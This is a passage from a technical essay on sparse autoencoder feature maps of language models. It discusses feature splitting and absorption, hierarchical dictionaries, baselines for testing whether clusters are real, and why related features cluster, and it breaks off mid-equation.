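Each branching point in the tree is a merge of two clusters, not a feature, so even a tree that fits perfectly has no parent concepts. If a dictionary has a "dog" feature and a "corgi" feature, both are at the bottom of the tree, perhaps side by side. The name "dogs" on a branch comes from whoever named the cluster. The tree can show that "corgi" resembles "greyhound", but this doesn't establish that the model has a concept covering both.

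A general feature may not even end up in the same branch as its specific cases. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Tree SAE*. They collected pairs from two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small in which one feature fired every time the other did. The absolute cosine between the two decoder vectors was 0.044 in one dictionary and 0.060 in the other. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so clustering by decoder cosine would usually separate these pairs. Some of the pairs are probably false matches, for reasons explained below, which may have lowered the figures.

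### Feature splitting

Feature splitting comes closer to a hierarchy, since it involves broad features as well as narrow ones. In the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues, the dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had more. Two of the three are the features for letters and for digits described earlier. The third fires on base64 that encodes ASCII text, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Encoded text also consists of letters and digits, so the three features don't divide base64 by a single criterion, unlike the branches of a classification.

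Splitting also doesn't always produce a tree. In one example, mathematics and physics features merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next, and Bricken and colleagues called the structure more complex than a tree.

A map of a single dictionary can't show splitting directly, because the broad feature belongs to one dictionary and the narrow ones to another. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how a feature for punctuation can split into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The wider dictionary then has no feature for punctuation in general, but each narrow decoder vector still contains the punctuation direction. This shared part would help keep the three features together on a map of decoder vectors, and a language model used to name regions would probably call theirs "punctuation".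 That name would correctly describe a concept in the model being mapped, even though no dot on the map stands for it.

Splitting also occurs in Gemma Scope, the source of the PAIR map. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier to recognize the first letter from the best single feature, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an added feature raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, since the separate features are easy to find.

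### Features with several parents

Leask and colleagues studied splitting more systematically, using eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and two from Gemma Scope. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a feature from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If the narrower dictionary then reconstructs activations better, the feature carries new information. If reconstruction gets worse, the dictionary now represents something twice, and the new feature should replace an old one. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used decoder cosine instead. They classed a feature as new if its cosine with every feature in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

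Bussmann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, report that doubling the width produced new concepts in only a third of the wider dictionary's features. The rest represented concepts the narrower dictionary already had, but more sparsely. Some of these had high cosine similarity with several features in the narrower dictionary. A tree can't represent those relationships because each branch has only one parent.

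Leask and colleagues illustrate the cause with an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe any coloured shape with six features, two of which fire at a time. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, only one of which fires at a time. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser. The feature for "blue square" then belongs under both "blue" and "square", but a dendrogram can place it under only one of them.

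Meta-SAEs, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the decoder vectors of another sparse autoencoder, were used to find such combinations in real dictionaries. A meta-SAE rebuilds each decoder vector as a sum of a few directions from a smaller set. For example, the vector of a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of the parts resembled features in narrower dictionaries. A map that gives each feature only one colour could group Einstein with physicists or with Germans, and either choice would hide the other connection.

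A meta-SAE produces parts for any set of vectors, much as clustering produces a tree, so its decompositions are convincing only as far as the parts rebuild the vectors well and make sense, which is a matter of judgement. If these decompositions hold up, no single width gives a complete list of basic features. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the width that suits the task. A map made at a different width would have different narrow features, some of which would combine the broad ones differently.

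### Feature absorption

Sometimes a dictionary keeps the general feature, but that feature fails to fire on some of the examples it should cover. Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption". In one of their examples, from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 seems to fire on words that start with "s", and it identifies them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on the word "short". Feature 1085, which is specific to that word, fires instead.

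The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the language model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction needs both to fire with strength 1, for a total of 2. If the feature for "short" instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). This lowers the penalty, so training tends to favour this solution.

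In a simulation with four known features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they fired independently. When a specific feature fired only if a more general one did, the autoencoder merged the general feature's direction into the specific feature and switched off the general feature whenever the specific one fired.

The researchers also tested whether feature 1085 supplies the "starts with S" information that the general feature normally supplies. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The decoder vector of feature 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. However, feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of the direction. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing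 any other feature. After they took the probe direction out of its vector, removing the feature had no significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The experiments concern only first letters. The metric misses cases in which several features share the absorbed direction, so the true rate is probably higher. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token. Their study therefore has no figure for layer 20, which the PAIR map may show.

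On a map, absorption makes the labels of general features misleading. A reader who finds a dot labelled "words starting with S" can't tell which words it misses, and the feature that covers "short" may be in another region, among words for size and length. The effect on the layout depends on the measure of closeness. If the mapmaker measures closeness by how often two features fire on the same token, the general feature and the specific one that absorbed it look unrelated because they never fire together. Without absorption, the specific feature would fire only where the general one does, so their overlap would be 1.

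Absorption has the opposite effect on decoder vectors, making them more similar. If a specific feature absorbs a general direction equal in length to its own, its cosine with the general feature rises from 0 to 0.71, and two specific features that both absorb it have a cosine of 0.5. Absorption may therefore be part of the reason a family of features sits close together on a map of decoder vectors. A dictionary that kept the general concept separate could scatter the same family across the map. The size of this effect will vary, and a cosine of 0.12, as for "short", would hardly change a feature's position.

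### Dictionaries trained to be hierarchical

Several groups have tried to build hierarchy into the dictionary itself. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attached a small dictionary to each general feature. Cao and colleagues arranged all features in a tree.

| | Matryoshka SAE | Muchane and colleagues | Tree SAE |
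|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | GPT-2 Small, layer 5 |
| Structure | Five nested dictionaries, the largest with 65,536 features | 16 or 64 specific features under each general one | 24,576 features in two or four levels |
| Each specific feature has an assigned parent | No | Yes, from the start | Yes, though training can reassign it |
| A specific feature can fire without its parent | Yes | No | No |

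In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation by themselves, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. (A further term, not shown, keeps features from dying.) The early features can't leave gaps for later ones to fill, because the smallest dictionary has to do without the later ones.

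With an average of 40 features firing per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one feature per letter instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Its decoder vectors were less similar to their nearest neighbours, as expected if absorption had been pulling them together. A UMAP plot might not show this difference, because UMAP evens out distances.

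These results are good evidence that general features survive, at least for spelling. They don't show which specific features belong under which general one, because a Matryoshka SAE only orders features roughly from general to specific. Bussmann and colleagues did compare parent and child features against a known tree, in a simulation with 20 features in 20 dimensions. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions, while in the standard SAE parent features failed to fire whenever a child fired.

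But simulations can give quite different results in harder settings. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) packed 256 features into 64 dimensions, with some features firing only alongside a parent. In 200 training runs, plain sparse autoencoders never recovered the full set of features, and they didn't merge parents with children either. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its best match, and the share of features that fired was 10 to 28 times the share in the real data. The result doesn't count against Matryoshka SAEs, because these dictionaries weren't hierarchical and lacked common improvements to training. It shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations very well without finding the features that produced them or their hierarchy.

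Muchane and colleagues started from a theory of how language models represent categories, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. When a general feature fires in their dictionary, one of the specific features under it can add such a part. This design improved reconstruction and reduced both absorption and duplicate features for different languages. For the same sentence in English and French, the two sets of eight strongest features on the last token shared about 3.8 features, compared with 3.1 for a standard dictionary.

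None of these measurements tests whether the children are special cases of their parents. The study relies on examples for that, and they are mixed. A feature for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who", which are kinds of question word. But a marriage feature has a child for divorce, a Bay Area feature has one for Stanford, and an airport feature has one for the size of airports. These associations are sensible, but the children aren't kinds of the thing their parent represents. The design only allows children to fire with their parents, so the fact that they do isn't evidence of a hierarchy of concepts either.

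Cao and colleagues address this problem most directly. Earlier work looked for parents by activation coverage, the share of the child's tokens on which the parent also fires. When the child is the rarer feature, this is the overlap coefficient applied to single tokens, and it has the same weakness. One feature that fired on 20% of the test tokens had no clear meaning but fully covered most of the specific features. Less common features can also be false parents. A feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" fully covered one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those tokens.

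They therefore added a second condition. A linear probe finds the direction that best separates the tokens on which the child fires from all others, and the decoder vectors of both parent and child must align with it. The score is the lower of the two alignments:

score = min(d\* · d_child, d\* · d_parent)

where d\* is the probe's direction. The politics feature fails this test. But alignment alone isn't enough either. For a feature about Monday, a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with the probe than the time feature did, and coverage was needed to rule it out.

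In a test with 100 parents per dictionary, a larger share of pairs met both conditions in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs or standard dictionaries. This is some evidence that the pairs are real, but the training loss was designed to align parents with their children's concepts, so the test partly measures whether training worked. Some assigned pairs still didn't meet both conditions. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they cover different cases. But unrelated features also rarely fire together, so the low figure doesn't show that the children belong to the same parent.

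The two conditions could also test branches of an ordinary dendrogram. For a region named "time", a researcher could look for a general time feature and check how well it covers the region's other features and aligns with their probes. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, however, absorption could make a genuine parent feature fail the test. The feature for words starting with "s" doesn't cover the feature for "short", even though "short" starts with "s".

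## Whether the clusters exist outside the picture

A clustering algorithm finds groups in any set of vectors, and a language model can name almost any group. Three kinds of evidence would suggest that a cluster on a map reflects something in the model being studied: its features are closer together than expected by chance, the grouping has some connection with how the model processes text, and a second dictionary trained from a different random start contains the same group.

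A cluster can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a tight cluster might come from a quirk of a single training run, and a cluster that appears in every run might reflect the text rather than anything the model learned.

### Closer than chance

If the 16,384 decoder vectors of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary were random directions, a feature's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of about 0.08, or four standard deviations above the average for a random pair. This baseline grows slowly with the width of the dictionary, reaching about 0.10 for a million features.

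Gemma Scope's decoder vectors are public, so anyone mapping the features could compute the cosine similarity between each feature in a dictionary and its nearest neighbour, then plot the results beside those for random directions. The plot would show how many features have neighbours closer than expected by chance.

A family of features can pass this test in one dictionary and fail it in a wider one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries on Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2, whose vectors have 3,072 numbers. They compared features for words that start with "a" and for longer prefixes such as "ap" and "ad". In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, the median cosine between these features was 0.144, eight standard deviations above chance. In a dictionary of about 131,000, it was 0.008, no different from chance. A map of the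 narrower dictionary would probably show a cluster of prefixes, and a map of the wider one might scatter them. This is one family in an embedding model, so it doesn't show that clusters in Gemma Scope would scatter in the same way.

Real decoder vectors vary more along some directions than others, so random vectors are too easy a baseline. Li and colleagues measured the decoder vectors' variance along each of their 100 main directions and found that it fell roughly as a power of the direction's rank. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B the exponent was −0.47, so the hundredth direction had about 11% of the variance of the first. The decline was gentler near the start and end of the model, with exponents of −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24, so the hundredth direction had about a third of the variance of the first. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer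 directions. However, the decline was steeper for decoder vectors than for activations, so the sparse autoencoder may cause part of it.

A stretched cloud of points puts random vectors closer together even if it contains no clusters. If the decline in layer 12 continued at the same rate through all 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation of a random cosine would rise from 0.021 to about 0.029, and the cosine between a typical random vector and its nearest neighbour would rise from 0.08 to about 0.11. A fair baseline would draw random vectors that match the real ones in their mean and in their spread along each direction.

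Li and colleagues also tried to measure clustering that the overall shape of the cloud doesn't explain. They estimated the entropy of the decoder vectors, a measure of how spread out they are, and subtracted it from the entropy of a smooth Gaussian cloud with the same shape. They call the difference the clustering entropy, so a larger value should mean more clustering. But they write that the vectors are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, and then that the clustering entropy is reduced there. Under their definition, these statements contradict each other. They may have meant that the plain entropy is reduced, but it's unclear from the wording which layers are the most clustered.

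The search for finer structure was less successful. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. The researchers first searched for such shapes among decoder vectors and found mostly noise. They then turned to activations for known word pairs, where parallelograms became clearer after they removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as word length. They chose what to remove with linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels showing which pairs belong together to find directions that separate the groups, so some of the improvement was inevitable.

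### Features that fire together

Stronger evidence would connect the positions of features with their behaviour. Li and colleagues looked for it in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in which about 41 features fire on a typical token. They counted which features fired in the same blocks of text from the Pile, a large public collection, and grouped the features using only these counts, not the decoder vectors.

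The researchers used spectral clustering, which takes a table of how strongly each pair of features is related, uses the table's eigenvectors to give every feature a few coordinates, and divides the features into as many groups as the user chooses. With two groups, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group mainly split into a part for chat, parliamentary debates and other short exchanges, and a part for long scientific papers. The researchers call these groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with every measure of co-firing they tried.

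To label the lobes, they ran another 10,000 documents through the model and noted, for each block, which lobe had the largest share of its features firing. They then compared the results with the Pile's record of each document's source. The names are therefore based on where the texts came from, which is more reliable than a language model's summary of feature labels.

Two tests compared the lobes with the decoder vectors. In the first, the researchers clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. They measured how well the two groupings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which is around 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. In the second, they trained a simple classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector, then tested it on the rest. In both tests, lobes based on the phi coefficient matched the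 decoder vectors best.

To compare the results with chance, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the cosine-based clusters in the first test and replaced the decoder vectors with random directions in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from these baselines. They conclude that the lobes are real and not a statistical fluke.

These huge numbers rule out very little. Shuffling the labels destroys any connection between co-firing and geometry, so the first test only shows that some connection exists. With thousands of features, even a modest connection is many standard deviations from zero. Suppose both methods divide 16,384 features into equal halves. Unrelated halves would agree on about 50% of the features. If they agreed on 64%, the mutual information would be about 950 standard deviations above chance, although its adjusted value would be only 0.06. The same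 result would be 37 standard deviations from chance if measured by the share of features on which the halves agree. The number of standard deviations depends so much on the measure and the sample size that it is almost useless for judging how well the groupings match.

The classifier test has a different weakness. It could succeed even if the features formed a smooth continuum from prose to code, because a classifier with one weight per dimension needs only a single direction along which code features differ from prose features.

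Any working sparse autoencoder should also show some connection between geometry and co-firing. A feature's encoder weights usually point in roughly the same direction as its decoder vector, so two features with similar decoder vectors will tend to respond to the same activations. A stricter baseline would be a sparse autoencoder trained in the same way on an untrained language model.

The test also concerns only two or three very broad groups, while a feature map may have dozens of named regions. A code lobe could be real even if the boundary between "web development" and "databases" were arbitrary. Li and colleagues also took a measurement closer to the scale of a map. They calculated each feature's phi coefficient with its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine and with features picked at random. Closer features had higher coefficients, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0, so nearby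 features on a map of decoder vectors are more likely to occur in the same texts.

### Maps of models that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues point out that a language model's activations reflect both the text and what the model does with it. Words that occur together in the text could produce related activations even in an untrained model. To see how much of a dictionary the text alone could account for, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on parts of recognizable contexts such as code or LaTeX, but the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

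Larger models complicate this result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared dictionaries for trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with dictionaries for randomized versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors with which the model starts processing each token. A third used the models' weights from before training. They also included a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

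They sampled 100 features from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B label them. The model then used each label to judge whether the feature had fired on marked tokens in a text. Randomized models often scored close to trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider for the smallest models than for the largest, which fits the earlier result for a one-layer model.

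Features from randomized models tended to fire on just one or a few distinct tokens at every layer, while features from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that fires on every "the" gets an accurate label and a high score, but it can arise in any model where "the" always starts with the same vector.

Heap and colleagues did not draw maps, but their results imply fairly clearly that a map of label embeddings can show regions the model did not learn. Suppose a dictionary for a fully randomized model has one feature for "onion", one for "garlic" and one for "butter". Their labels would be accurate and would have similar embeddings, so a map of label embeddings would show a cooking region even though the model has learned nothing about food. A map of decoder vectors would be less likely to show one, because the three tokens start with unrelated random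 vectors. If the model kept its trained embeddings, however, those could already place words for food near one another. Anyone who publishes a map of label embeddings should therefore publish one for a randomized model too, and treat any region that appears on both as evidence about language in general.

The geometry of decoder vectors does seem to distinguish trained models from random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, studied how evenly decoder vectors share the available space. They used a quantity called leverage, which for feature i is

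hᵢ = dᵢᵀ (Σⱼ dⱼdⱼᵀ)⁻¹ dᵢ

where every decoder vector dᵢ has length one. A feature has high leverage if few others point in similar directions. The leverages always add up to the number of dimensions, so only their distribution can vary. For N features in D dimensions, the ratio

R = D / (N(N − D)) × (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − N)

is 1 when all features have the same leverage and grows as the leverages become more unequal. Three arrows on a plane at 120 degrees to one another each have leverage 2/3, so R is 1. If two arrows point right and one points up, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and R is 1.33.

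Borobia and colleagues calculated R for 24 published sparse-autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from another language model. All 40 scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, while random vectors of the same number and dimension scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. They also compared two dictionaries for each of ten layers of the small model SmolLM2-135M, one trained on the real model and one on a randomly initialized copy, using the same training procedure and data. The dictionaries for the random copy scored 1.0038 to 1.0065, and those for the real model scored at least 1.0105. The uneven geometry therefore seems to come from what the model learned and not from fitting an autoencoder, although only one model has been compared in this way.

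Uneven leverage and clustering are different properties. If two arrows point right and two point up, they form two perfect clusters, but every arrow has leverage 1/2 and R is exactly 1. Borobia and colleagues make this point with a larger example in which many features are exact copies of one another. Their result shows that trained dictionaries differ from random ones in some respect, but not that the regions on a map are the difference. Measuring nearest-neighbour cosines in the same pair of dictionaries would be a more direct test and would need only the decoder vectors.

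### Dictionaries with random parts

Another approach keeps the real language model and makes part of the dictionary random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one baseline, they froze the decoder vectors at random values, so training adjusted only the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder weights instead, so training set only the firing thresholds and the decoder. In the third, training could move the decoder vectors, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

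The baselines came close to fully trained dictionaries. They scored 0.87 for the accuracy of their labels, compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionaries, and 0.69 for how well single features identified known concepts, compared with 0.72. In a test of whether changing features could edit particular facts, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained dictionaries 0.72. The baselines were worse at reconstruction, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

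The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. If two features with unrelated starting points both moved that far towards the same direction, their cosine would be about 0.36, far above the 0.08 expected for random neighbours. Training could therefore produce clear clusters within this limit, so the good scores don't prove that learning is unnecessary.

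The baseline with fixed decoder vectors is more useful for judging maps. Its features would have random positions on a map of decoder vectors by construction, but they fire on real patterns in Gemma's activations and can have good labels. A mapmaker could lay them out with the same UMAP settings, cluster them, and have the same language model name the clusters. If people found that map about as convincing as the real one, the impression of order would come from the layout and the naming. The regions on the real map would be much more credible if the baseline's regions looked like random assortments of topics.

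### Whether the model uses the groups

The results so far concern where features are and when they fire, so a cluster could still reflect a pattern in the activations that the later layers don't use. Bricken and colleagues note that training a dictionary uses no information about what the model does with the activations afterwards. So if a feature's effects on the model's predictions match its label, the dictionary's training can't have built in that match.

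In one test, the language model Claude saw a token and a label based on the texts where a feature fires, and had to predict whether the feature would make that token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for single neurons, while guessing would be right half the time. This is decent evidence that the model uses many individual features in ways that fit their labels.

A researcher could test a cluster in the same way, by removing all the features in a cookery cluster from the model's activations and measuring how much worse the model predicts recipes and other texts. Removing any set of active features will do some damage, so the comparison should be with an equal number of features from outside the cluster that have the same total firing strength on the same recipes. Even then, a large effect would show only that the features matter for recipes, and features found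 by searching the labels for food words might matter just as much. For the evidence to support the cluster as a unit, its features would also have to affect predictions in similar ways, such as by making the same ingredients more likely.

### Recurrence in a second run

If the clusters are a property of the language model, they should reappear in a newly trained dictionary. Researchers have mostly tested this for single features. Bricken and colleagues compared features across two one-layer models and found a median firing correlation of 0.72 between a feature and its best match in the other model, well above the 0.46 for neurons. Picking the best match among many candidates inflates both figures, but slightly more for features because there were more of them to choose from. Low correlations may simply mean that the two dictionaries split the same broad concept in different ways.

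In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and the data the same and varied only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched features by similarity before comparing runs. Some features had no counterpart in another run, and many of these "orphan" features were still quite interpretable. A map of one dictionary therefore shows only a sample of the possible features, and a gap on the map doesn't show that the model lacks a concept.

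Peng and colleagues report more encouraging results. They argue that larger dictionaries recover a growing share of a fixed stock of basic features, starting with the most common ones. In their dictionaries of 4,096 features for two embedding models, about 70% of the decoder vectors had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every one of five wider dictionaries. They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, including one made from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, depending on the pair of collections. For directions found by principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so similarity between the collections probably doesn't explain the matches. Common features were more likely to match than rare ones.

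These findings don't necessarily conflict. Paulo and Belrose show that reruns differ, and Peng and colleagues show that a substantial core remains when the width and data change. Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, so their percentages may not apply to the layers of Gemma 2.

Stable features don't guarantee stable clusters. The wider dictionary still had features for the prefixes, but they had moved apart. A cluster could also reappear in another run even if its features don't. One run might divide cooking into baking, frying and boiling, and another into meat, vegetables and desserts. Few of the features would match, but both maps would have a cooking region in about the same part of the original space.

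Bricken and colleagues offer some evidence that clusters recur across dictionary sizes. They used UMAP to lay out the decoder vectors of three dictionaries, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, on a single plane. The plot showed clusters for base64 and Arabic script, along with many other tight groups. This is a mild form of recurrence because the three dictionaries shared a model and a data source, and the evidence is limited to the plot and selected examples.

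A proper test would be to cluster the features of two runs separately. For features with a match in the other run, the adjusted Rand index would measure how closely the two groupings agree. A researcher could assign each unmatched feature to the cluster with the nearest centre in the other run, then check whether that cluster has a similar name. Reporting the result for each cluster would be more useful than reporting a single average, because a viewer could then see, for example, that the region for Arabic script returned in nine runs out of ten and the region for "abstract relations" in only two.

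### What a good name proves

A name can fit a cluster even if the grouping is arbitrary, because a broad enough phrase fits nearly anything. If 30% of a dictionary's features concern programming, a random group of 50 will have about 15 of them, and a language model might reasonably call the group "technical terms and code". This matters because names are probably the main reason viewers find clusters convincing. When a region of 300 features is called "legal proceedings" and most of the labels one checks are about courts, it's hard to believe that the group is arbitrary.

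Shuffled clusters provide a baseline for testing whether cluster names describe their members. The mapmaker keeps the cluster sizes, assigns features to the clusters at random, and has the same model name them with the same prompt. Another model then gets a cluster's name and a mix of features from inside and outside the cluster, and decides which ones belong. If it scores 80% on real clusters and 55% on shuffled ones, the real clusters' names carry information about their members, but if it scores 75% on the shuffled ones, those names carry very little.

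An intruder test checks clusters without using their names. A judge sees example texts for six features, five from one cluster and one from elsewhere, and tries to pick out the outsider. Random guessing would be right one time in six, or about 20 times in 120 trials, and more than 28 correct answers would be unlikely by chance. The judge should see the texts on which the features fire instead of the features' labels, especially if the map uses label embeddings. Clusters made from similar labels will contain similar labels, so testing them with labels would be circular.

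What the test can show depends on the choice of intruder. Picking a chemistry feature out of a group about courts is easy, and success shows only that the cluster has a theme. A feature from just across the boundary, such as one about contracts in a neighbouring region called "business", is much harder to spot. If judges reliably find distant intruders but not nearby ones, the cluster has a real theme but an arbitrary boundary. This result seems likely for much of a feature map, given that HDBSCAN found so few dense groups among Gemma's decoder vectors.

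A cluster can also pass every version of the test without reflecting anything the model learned. On a map of label embeddings, features for single food words would form a coherent group even in a randomized model, and judges would immediately spot a legal term among them.

### What the dictionary leaves out

These tests cover only the features in a dictionary, not what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. For the one-layer model, the main dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the benefit that the relevant part of the model brings to its predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading such percentages as the share of the model explained, because each further gain may require many more features.

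The Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 looks better by this measure, recovering almost 99% of the benefit based on Neuronpedia's loss figures. But removing a layer's whole activation damages the model so badly that nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The reconstruction increases the loss by 0.11. If that is in nats, as is usual, the model typically assigns about 10% less probability to the correct next token. That is a noticeable loss of ability, and a map doesn't show which topics it affects.

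The missing features probably fire less often than the ones a dictionary finds. Korznikov and colleagues simulated activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, some of which fired far more often than others. JumpReLU dictionaries, the type used in Gemma Scope, and two other types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. A fourth type, which allows a fixed number of features to fire on each input, recovered 43%. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features than simulated ones. If they behave similarly, a map will show the common concepts and lack many of the rare ones, even when the dictionary reconstructs the activations well.

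Dead features can also distort the tests. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dead feature's decoder vector changes the leverage of every other feature, so two dictionaries that do the same thing can get different scores. Nearest-neighbour cosines, clusters and UMAP layouts have the same weakness. Mapmakers can avoid it by dropping dead features before calculating anything.

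## Why related features lie close together

If a cluster of decoder vectors isn't a product of the layout or the clustering, something in training must have moved its features together. Toy models that Anthropic published in 2022 suggested instead that features repel one another, and Bricken and colleagues began their study picturing feature directions as roughly evenly spaced.

The prediction is based on interference, the faint signal that a feature adds along the directions of other features when it fires. A network can easily remove a negative signal, because ReLU turns it into zero, but a positive one looks like another feature firing weakly. Two features can share a dimension if they point in opposite directions, so that a value of 3 means the first feature fires and −3 means the second does. This works as long as they don't fire together, and sparse, independent features rarely do.

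Trained dictionaries contain families of features with small angles between them, such as a family for base64 and another for Arabic script. These families make up only part of a dictionary, since HDBSCAN classed more than 90% of Gemma's decoder vectors as noise, meaning they belonged to no cluster. Researchers have proposed that features in a family lie close together because they have similar effects, occur together in text, or cover parts of one continuous concept.

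### Similar effects

Bricken and colleagues suspect that related features lie close together mainly because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. Features that predict the same next tokens should push the activation in similar directions. For example, a model may have several features that fire on full stops in different kinds of text, and all of them should predict a token that begins with a space and a capital letter.

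The base64 features for letters and digits have similar directions and similar logit weights, except on digit tokens. Bricken and colleagues trace this exception to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It would have merged "8" followed by "9" into the single token "89", so a one-digit token never has another digit after it. Separate features for letters and digits therefore help the model predict the next token even in random base64, but their effects on the prediction need to differ only slightly.

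This argument is plausible but incomplete. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is roughly a linear function of its decoder vector, so features with similar directions have similar effects. But the argument depends on the reverse, that features with similar effects must have similar directions. If part of the activation has no effect on the output, two features can differ in that part and still lead to the same predictions. A model with many layers has even more ways to turn different directions into the same output.

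If similar effects cause most of the clustering, neighbouring features on a map of decoder vectors promote similar next tokens but may fire on text about different subjects. A feature for full stops in court judgments could sit beside one for full stops in recipes. Labels describe the texts on which a feature fires, so a viewer who reads only the labels might think the map is wrong to place these two together. Comparing the tokens that the two features promote would show whether their effects are similar.

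Even close neighbours can differ in the contexts they respond to and the words they promote. The smallest dictionary in the Anthropic study has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes "denominator" and "remainder". A larger dictionary has one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

### Interference that helps

Features that often occur together may also lie close together because their interference is useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this idea in a setting where each feature is a word, so the true features are known in advance. After excluding very common words such as prepositions, they took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the text into chunks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and represented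 each chunk as a list f of 10,000 zeros and ones, showing which of the words appeared in it. They used about 1.6 million of these lists as training data.

An autoencoder then compressed each list to m numbers and tried to rebuild it. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this network has far fewer hidden numbers than inputs. It stands in for the language model, which has to store many features in little room. Each word i has one vector wᵢ, which the network uses both to store the word and to read it back. The rebuilt value is

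f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

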